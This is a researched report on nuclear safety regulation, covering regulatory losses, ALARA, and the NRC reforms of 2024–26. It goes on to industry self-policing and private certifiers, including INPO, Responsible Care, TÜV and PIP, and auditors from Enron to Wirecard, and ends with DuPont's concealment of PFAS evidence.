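*The Effects of Regulation on the Performance of Nuclear Power* (Hulkower, 1986) found that most of the difference in reported regulatory losses came from how owners classified them. German owners had replaced cooling pipes under heavy pressure from regulators but recorded the work as voluntary. American owners recorded repairs to corroded steam generators as regulatory, although the equipment would have needed attention anyway.

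| Share of output lost to regulation, 1975–84 | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| German pipe replacement added | – | +5.9 |
| American steam generator work removed | −1.7 | – |
| American cooling system inspections and violations removed | −0.3 | – |
| As reclassified | 8.7% | 10.3% |

Hulkower concluded that regulation did not explain the poorer American performance. Which country lost more to regulation is uncertain, because German losses exceed American ones only if regulators caused at least 73 per cent of the pipe replacement, and he accepted that owners might have done some of it anyway. But even the reported difference of 6.3 percentage points is much smaller than the gap in output. He suggested that the best American utilities, like the German ones, inspected more than the rules required and fixed problems early.

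### Would utilities have built the missing reactors?

American utilities ordered far more reactors in the early 1970s than they turned out to need. In 1974 they expected peak demand for electricity to grow by 7.6 per cent a year over the next decade, but it grew by 2.9 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992). After ten years, demand was therefore 36 per cent below the forecast. Utilities would have cancelled many orders whatever the safety rules, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island.

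Cost still mattered for the plants that utilities did need. In 1988 nuclear electricity from the major private utilities cost an average of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 3.4 cents for building and financing the plant. Coal power cost 3.1 cents. If nuclear plants had been 15 per cent cheaper to build, as in the containment example, their electricity would still have cost about 5.1 cents. Halving the building cost would have brought the cost of electricity to 3.9 cents.

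These averages are a rough guide, since they cover plants of all ages and a utility would have compared a new nuclear plant with a new coal plant. The cheapest nuclear plants also produced electricity for 1.6 cents, less than the cheapest coal plants. Regulation could therefore have changed some decisions, especially where coal was expensive, but the averages are weak evidence that safety rules alone kept nuclear power from replacing coal.

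In *Nuclear Power*, a paper from a free-market institute, Bradley (2026) blames overregulation for an overpriced reactor fleet, but he also blames subsidies for encouraging utilities to build large, untested designs too quickly. He thinks a free market would favour fossil fuels for new power plants. If he is right, removing both the safety rules and the subsidies might have produced fewer reactors and more pollution.

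### Deaths from the replacement power

Germany and Japan provide clearer evidence of the effects of losing nuclear power. Both shut down working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so researchers don't have to guess whether the reactors would have been built.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They then estimated how the extra emissions changed air quality and calculated the resulting deaths from the known effects of pollution. If the closures also led companies to build more wind and solar power, the true number would be lower.

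In Japan, electricity prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and people there used less electricity. By comparing regions, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the country's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,500. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that campaigns to save electricity also increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Neither estimate includes the effects of pollution from the fossil fuels that Japan burned in place of nuclear power.

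Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato used a simpler method in 2019. They multiplied the electricity from each fuel by an average number of deaths per unit, and calculated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from 2011 to 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. This method is less reliable for individual countries, because a modern coal plant with good filters kills far fewer people than an old one. They also estimated the benefit of a better policy than simply keeping the reactors open.

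These numbers are large compared with those for nuclear accidents. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, though other estimates are several times higher. By the German estimate, pollution from the replacement power would kill 4,000 people in under four years.

This is a strong argument against closing sound reactors but a weaker one against safety rules, because these plants were closed out of fear of accidents, not because of construction costs. The Fukushima accident led both Japan and Germany to shut down undamaged reactors. A rule that prevented such an accident would also have prevented many of the later deaths from pollution, cold and heat. The comparison should therefore credit safety rules with the nuclear power they preserve, although nobody knows how many accidents they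 have prevented.

### The regulatory ratchet

In a regulatory ratchet, officials add safety rules after each scare and seldom remove them, so costs only rise. Officials have an incentive to do this because the public will blame them for a meltdown but rarely for preventing a reactor from being built.

Hulkower describes an American example from the late 1970s, when the NRC required costly new analyses of whether pipes would survive earthquakes, and changes to plants that failed the analysis. The usual remedy was to add snubbers, which act as shock absorbers. German regulators waited while engineers improved their methods, and by 1982 the analysis showed that pipes survived better with fewer snubbers. Utilities in both countries also feared that if they did extra inspections voluntarily, regulators would make them permanent. A ratchet can therefore discourage firms from trying better safety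 practices.

Critics see the same pattern in the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. American law limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. For about 50 years, ALARA has also required plants, hospitals and laboratories to reduce doses below those limits where practical. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. Under that model, every reduction brings some benefit, as the American Institute of Physics explains.

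The model is almost impossible to test at low doses. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a tiny increase is hard to detect. A National Academies committee estimated in 2006 that 10 rem raises lifetime cancer risk by about one percentage point. Under the model, 0.1 rem would then raise it by 0.01 points, and a study would need about 380 million people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

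In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, the engineer Jack Devanney argues that the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. If a company finds a way to save money, regulators can decide that it is now reasonable to spend the savings on lower doses. A fixed price for dose would prevent this. In 1975 the NRC valued reductions in reactors' releases at $1,000 per person-rem (one rem to one person). At that price, a company need not spend $100,000 to spare 50 people one rem each, however profitable it is. The problem returns if inspectors ignore the price and rely on their own sense of what is reasonable.

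The NRC now believes that ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") led to subjective enforcement and to spending with little safety benefit, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In July 2026 it proposed dropping the rule and requiring specific precautions as doses approach the legal limits. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and also to go as slowly as reasonably achievable.

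Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that companies would lose a reason to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC and the industry expect radiation doses to stay far below the limits anyway, because working in more radioactive areas is slow and expensive, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). If they are right, repeal will do little harm but also save existing plants little money.

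The agency's own estimate suggests that the savings are small. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's 94 reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. By Hulkower's figures, shutting down a large plant for one day in the 1980s cost its owner about $1 million in replacement power. The NRC's estimate leaves out benefits that the agency could not quantify, and Nieh expects the largest gains to come from new, smaller designs. Still, the estimate gives little support to the view that ALARA, as the NRC now applies it, is a major reason for the high cost of nuclear power.

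The agency also kept the linear model. President Trump had ordered it to consider fixed limits, but it concluded that the evidence did not support declaring any dose safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The main dose limits would stay the same, but some workers could exceed the annual limit if their dose over several years stayed low enough, and the agency could vary the public limits case by case.

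### Reform since 2024

Congress began the current reforms with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and it cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with an executive order that required the agency to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Nieh cites the electricity demand of AI data centres as one reason for the faster timetable.

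By March 2026 the agency was considering or carrying out 28 rule changes in response, according to *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026). In October it completed a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors built under the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that supporters called the old process slow and expensive, while opponents feared that classified military data would weaken civilian oversight. The agency says it will still review each design independently.

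A November rule set strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence. The NRC withdrew two of its more restrictive proposals, including limits on which non-lawyers may represent challengers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The agency is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would concentrate on new or noteworthy safety issues. It would no longer regularly review safety research, and it would lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the savings at about $390,000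 a year. That is little money, so the case for the change depends on whether the committee was delaying licences without making reactors safer.

The rules also matter less if the people applying them can't resist political pressure. By law, a president could remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of these reasons. A year later, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that presidents may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will.

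Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence from party politics (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). In November a federal judge relied on the Supreme Court's ruling to reject a lawsuit by a dismissed member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes (Hoff, 2026, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*).

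The NRC is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Fewer experts will be checking more new designs against tighter deadlines, and a president committed to expanding nuclear power can dismiss the commissioners they work for. Hausman thought the threat of closure helped keep private owners careful, and that threat may weaken if a commissioner could be dismissed for closing a plant. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, though, and a shorter rulebook might let inspectors concentrate on serious hazards.

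## Industry self-policing and private certifiers

American reactor operators run their own inspectorate, which would keep working if the government's became weaker. Some critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission think the industry's inspectorate already does a better job. Chemical makers have also tried to police themselves, while device makers hire private bodies to certify their products and listed companies hire them to certify their accounts. Industry pays for the checking in all these arrangements, but the results have differed widely.

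### How reactor operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation reached the public. Devanney points out that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. The shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and saved the reactor, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

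The industry had grown confident on a short record. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 400 reactor-years without a major event before the accident. By the arithmetic used earlier for meltdowns, the true rate could still have been as high as one major accident every 130 reactor-years.

The Kemeny Commission wanted stricter government standards for nuclear power but thought that meeting them would not guarantee safety. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* therefore also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." In December 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives.

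In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in detail while considering it as a model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there, including time watching crews handle simulated emergencies. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and came for that one inspection. INPO could hire good people because it matched industry salaries. It paid them from dues, which brought its 2010 budget to $99 million.

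INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites earned a 1. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but every November its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them how every site had done. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

Poor grades also cost operators money. Their mutual insurance company, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could look at the grades once a year and charged well-rated sites less. No operator had tried to leave INPO, but the insurer would probably have considered withdrawing cover from one that did, so membership was in effect compulsory.

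INPO earned its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

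### Did INPO cause the improvement?

Wallace, a former vice chairman of the reactor owner Constellation Energy, reports that a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91 per cent thirty years after INPO's founding. Automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to about zero, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, gives nearly the same figures. Ellis had been INPO's chief executive, so neither man was neutral, but few people dispute that the plants came to run much better.

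Every American operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Government oversight changed at the same time. A ten-year review by the NRC describes "substantial changes" in its own practices and the industry's after the accident. Even Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with a surplus of power plants.

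West German reactors, which were not overseen by INPO, ran much better than American ones in the early 1980s, so American plants had room to improve by copying others. Companies that bought reactors around 2000 had a stronger commercial reason to keep them running. Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the fleet's average performance.

The figures also measure safety indirectly, since a count of shutdowns doesn't show whether the backup cooling would work. INPO's inspectors did look at such systems, but outsiders can't check whether the sites they graded badly went on to have more dangerous faults, because the grades are secret.

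INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it spread good practice in the areas that improved, such as refueling speed. How much is unclear. INPO and the NRC work so closely that they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and it is hard to imagine data that would separate their effects.

### Would it have worked without a regulator?

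Devanney goes much further and argues that plants would operate just as well without the NRC. INPO's inspectors had run reactors and knew where to look, he writes, while the NRC's focused on paperwork. A university reactor manager told him he used to plant a harmless error in his records before each NRC inspection. The inspector would find it, the manager would apologise, and both would be satisfied. A reader of Devanney's essay who had worked at a plant recalled that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but fight the NRC when they thought it was wrong.

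These stories make it plausible that INPO had more influence on daily work, though two anecdotes can't show which body prevented more accidents. Devanney also thinks INPO is a poor model in some respects, because it is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities and has no reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He told the same reader that he isn't proposing to replace the NRC with INPO. He would prefer competing inspection firms that report to the plants' insurers.

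He attributes INPO's success to a 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, which made the operators insure each other. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main scholarly study of INPO, expresses a similar idea. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how the law worked at the time. Private insurance covered the first $160 million of harm to the public. Beyond that, every reactor's owner had to pay an equal share of up to $5 million per reactor, whoever had caused the accident. With about 100 reactors, this provided up to another $500 million, and nobody in the industry had to pay for harm beyond the combined total.

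Suppose there are *N* reactors, each with the same yearly chance *p* of an accident that triggers the full payment *A*. The owner of one reactor can then expect to pay

*A* × *p* a year for its own accidents, and *A* × *p* × (*N* − 1) for everyone else's

At the time, the NRC estimated the chance of a meltdown at 0.03 per cent a year. At that rate, the owner's own reactor adds $1,500 a year to the expected payment and the other 99 add $148,500. Shared liability therefore gives an owner far more reason to inspect other owners' reactors than to repair its own. Dubin and Rothwell found a similar weakness when they modelled how quickly owners would install a new safety system. Raising the shared payment from $5 million to $65 million shortened the time to installation only from 3.8 years to 3.6. Cutting the payment by 30 per cent for owners who installed the system shortened it to 1.65 years.

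The expected payments also look too small to explain why INPO was founded. Its 2010 budget was about $950,000 per reactor, several times the expected payment even after adjusting for inflation. Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million in 1988, and the maximum has since passed $150 million, so Devanney's argument fits the present better than it fits 1979. In 1979 the founders mainly shared a fear that another accident would lead the public and the government to close all their plants, and that fear depended on the government having the power to close them.

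Rees drew a similar conclusion. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish operators who ignored INPO. Peach Bottom fits this account. INPO complained about problems there for more than two years, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to stop. The case also partly supports Devanney, because INPO's inspectors found the problems first and the NRC might have acted much later without them.

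Self-policing has done badly where the government stepped back. The oil spill commission describes how, in 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their mortgage investments. The oil industry's trade association both wrote the safety standards and lobbied against regulation, and industry representatives told the commission that the standards had sunk to a level almost every company could already meet.

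Ellis adds reasons why other industries would find INPO hard to copy. Most utilities served separate regions and hardly competed. They used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers inspect their plants for two weeks.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. At the end of the 1980s, the industry's main American trade association tried to win back public trust with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt but that had nothing like INPO's inspections.

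The programme contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and although the association could expel a company, it had never done so.

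King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. To add up different chemicals, they gave more weight to those for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from its size and line of business.

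Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly. Members fell behind other firms in the same line of business by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' cuts sped up by only about 2 points.

The evidence that membership slowed a company's improvement is weaker than these figures suggest. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. King and Lenox claimed only that the programme had not made members improve faster.

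*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) discusses two further studies, both published by the same two economists in 2013. The first covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, so the economists looked for influences on membership that should not directly affect a given plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of the average decline.

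The second study found the opposite for accidents. Across 2,963 plants in the same years, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger figure relies on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by influencing whether a firm joined. A company under such pressure might well run its plants more carefully in general, so the smaller estimate is probably safer to rely on.

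| Study | Plants and years | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–96 | Pollution fell no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| 2013 pollution study | 3,278, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| 2013 accident study | 2,963, 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |

Companies may have followed the safety codes because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, the programme helped firms do what was already in their interest. Even this benefit seems to have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members.

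### What outside certification added

Companies could also easily join the programme without keeping its commitments. Li and colleagues recount that in 1992 a consumer group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the plants had promised to disclose. By the reported percentages, about 19 answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these did not check whether a plant was obeying the law. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years.

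King believes that effective programmes need an outside threat and impartial checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cites a government report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. It is less clear that Responsible Care's new audits changed what the plants did. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant difference between members' plants and others in how accidents changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants, although an early draft had reported a reduction.

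Accidents are rare enough that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Emissions are common, so the lack of an effect on them is more informative. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one while polluting as much as before.

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Other industries already have the system of competing inspectors that Devanney favours, and he cites Germany's TÜV organisations as an example. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

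In March 2010 French inspectors visited PIP's factory after surgeons reported that the company's implants were rupturing unusually often. They found that PIP had been filling most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

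TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Mas told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the unapproved gel from the inspectors. The certifier's main task was to check the company's quality system and design documents, and it did not routinely test implants or examine purchase records. Comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold could have exposed the fraud without laboratory work.

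Victims sued the certifier because PIP had gone bankrupt. A German patient argued that the certifier should have inspected the invoices and made surprise visits. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, or to test devices, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's federal court then rejected her claim. In a separate case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

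French courts also disagreed with each other at first. A commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. Appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the certifier negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Certifiers have little reason to risk annoying a client when the penalty for negligence is so delayed and uncertain.

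Devanney could reply that PIP's insurer had too little at stake, since the company's policy covered only harm that occurred in France and most of the implants went abroad. His system depends on insurers who would bear the loss and so insist on competent inspectors. The distinction is fair, but it means the insurance has to be large enough to worry the insurer. If it isn't, a manufacturer that can choose among inspectors will tend to look for a lenient one, as factory owners did in Gujarat.

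The EU now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and to test samples of the product or its materials. The manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays it.

### Company auditors from Enron to Wirecard

Listed companies have to hire an accounting firm to examine their accounts, and investors rely on its opinion. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had been hiding debt in partnerships it controlled, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen then gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

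An auditor's reputation protects investors only if the firm can control the people whose careers depend on a single client. Economists had often argued that a large auditor would not risk its reputation for one client, and this should have applied to Andersen, which earned less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue of over $9 billion from Enron. But the partner in charge of the account had much more to lose than the firm did if Enron left, and he was the one dealing with Enron's managers.

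Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing a selection of their audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so audit firms can't cut off its money. The same law prohibited auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the audited company continued to pay the auditor.

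Several studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. Some countries did not let the board's inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups did not differ in these ways before inspections began. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but the timing makes this a fairly good comparison.

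Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett estimated the effect of inspections by using the different times at which they reached audit firms and companies. They found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once a company's auditor came under the new system, which implies that investors trusted the numbers more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that over 600 small audit firms left the market after the law passed, and that these firms had tended to do worse work. The changes to consulting and to the choice of auditor took effect around the same time, so this last result can't be credited to the board's inspections alone.

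The board's own figures are weaker evidence of whether audits improved. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 34 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The inspectors select many audits for their apparent risk, and their strictness may vary from year to year, so the trend is a poor guide to the typical audit.

Audit firms can also try to evade the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from a former board employee the firm had hired. They reviewed those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the board's inspections keep auditors honest only if auditors can't predict which work will be checked.

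Oversight did not prevent a similar failure in Germany. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. Auditors routinely check balances with a client's bank, but the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held Wirecard's money, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard.

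Germany also relied on a private, industry-backed panel to examine the accounts of listed companies. In early 2019 the financial regulator asked the panel to look into Wirecard, but it put one person on the case and had not finished when the company collapsed. The regulator, meanwhile, had banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had questioned its accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other firms of public importance.

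### Payment, secrecy, punishment and shared harm

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What sanction follows | Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All operators, through dues | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, closure by the NRC | Yes, through shared liability and fear of closure |
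| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members, who assessed themselves | The trade association | Expulsion, which it never used in the 1990s | Yes, through the industry's reputation |
| PIP and TÜV Rheinland | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the certifier | Loss of the certificate, damages many years later | Only slightly |
| Enron and Andersen | The audited company | Investors, who saw only the final opinion | Lawsuits, prosecution and loss of clients | Only slightly, as rivals took over Andersen's clients |
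| US auditors since 2002 | The audited company, with compulsory fees for the overseer | The overseer, and the public in part | Fines and bans | Only slightly |

Industry pays for the checking in every row of the table, including INPO's, so payment alone can't explain why some arrangements worked better. It matters more whether the firm being checked can replace the checker. Reactor operators could not replace INPO with a more lenient checker, whereas the checkers for PIP and Enron knew those firms could take their business elsewhere.

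Publicity seems to matter less than one might expect. INPO's secrecy may even have helped, because operators could admit mistakes without seeing them in a newspaper. The insurer and the regulator could still learn about the worst plants and act on the information. The American audit overseer also withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. By contrast, the Responsible Care reports went to an association that did not want to punish its members.

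Shared harm is not enough to make an industry police itself. Chemical companies suffered together after Bhopal, but their pollution record did not improve faster under Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest this was because the companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend through public relations without reducing pollution. The number of companies probably mattered too. INPO could gather 26 chief executives in one room, while well over a thousand chemical firms stayed outside Responsible Care and shared its public benefits without contributing.

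It is hard to punish a private certifier severely when few others can replace it. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large international audit firms from five to four. Banning another would leave hundreds of big companies looking for an auditor at once, and some could not use the remaining three because those firms already sold them consulting. After Wirecard's collapse, Germany's audit regulator let EY keep its existing clients.

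## What company archives and weapons inspections revealed about concealment

PIP's managers knew for years what was in their implants and their certifier did not, but outsiders could prove this only after French inspectors visited the factory. Lawsuits, defections and lost wars have given outsiders access to other companies' and governments' records and facilities. Historians can then compare what a company or government knew with what its overseer knew at the time, which is about as direct a measure of the gap between them as anyone has.

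This evidence is strongly biased, because a firm that hid something well still keeps its archive private. The exposed cases can show how concealment works and how it ends, but not how common it is.

### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of industrial chemicals that repel water and oil and hardly break down. 3M used one of them, PFOS, in its Scotchgard fabric protector. It also made another, PFOA, and sold it to DuPont for manufacturing Teflon. The companies called PFOA C8. Both chemicals build up in human blood.

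In 1998 a West Virginia farmer sued DuPont over waste from its factory, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's internal papers. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 documents Bilott had gathered against the research published at the time. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon chemicals enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled".

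DuPont also had evidence from its own workers. In 1978 its doctor found raised liver enzymes unusually often among staff who worked near Teflon. The company had two laboratories repeat the tests, used the more permissive of their two definitions of normal, and decided there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. It then asked about eight pregnancies among exposed workers. Two of the babies had eye defects, and a third had C8 in its cord blood. DuPont moved women away from C8 in 1981, but wrote in a memo for employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

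| Year | What the companies knew or did | What the EPA knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–70 | DuPont finds liver damage in rats and calls C8 highly toxic when inhaled | The agency opens in December 1970 |
| 1970s | 3M finds PFOS and PFOA in fish | From 1977 the law requires firms to report substantial risks at once |
| 1981 | DuPont finds C8 in a newborn's cord blood and does not report it | – |
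| Mid-1980s | DuPont finds C8 in tap water near its factory and does not report it | – |
| 1998–2000 | 3M reports PFOS in the general public's blood, then announces that it will stop making it | Starts to investigate the chemicals |
| 2001 | – | Receives DuPont's papers from Bilott |
| 2004–05 | DuPont settles | Brings a case over the missing reports |
| 2006 | Eight companies agree to phase out C8 by 2015 | Negotiates the voluntary phase-out |
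| 2024 | – | Sets the first enforceable national limits for drinking water |

The papers are stronger evidence that the company stayed silent than that C8 caused harm. Two defects in eight births are too few to establish a cause, and a scientific panel funded by a later DuPont settlement found no probable link between C8 and birth defects. The panel did find probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and four other conditions. The law required companies to report evidence that reasonably pointed to a substantial risk, even if it did not prove harm.

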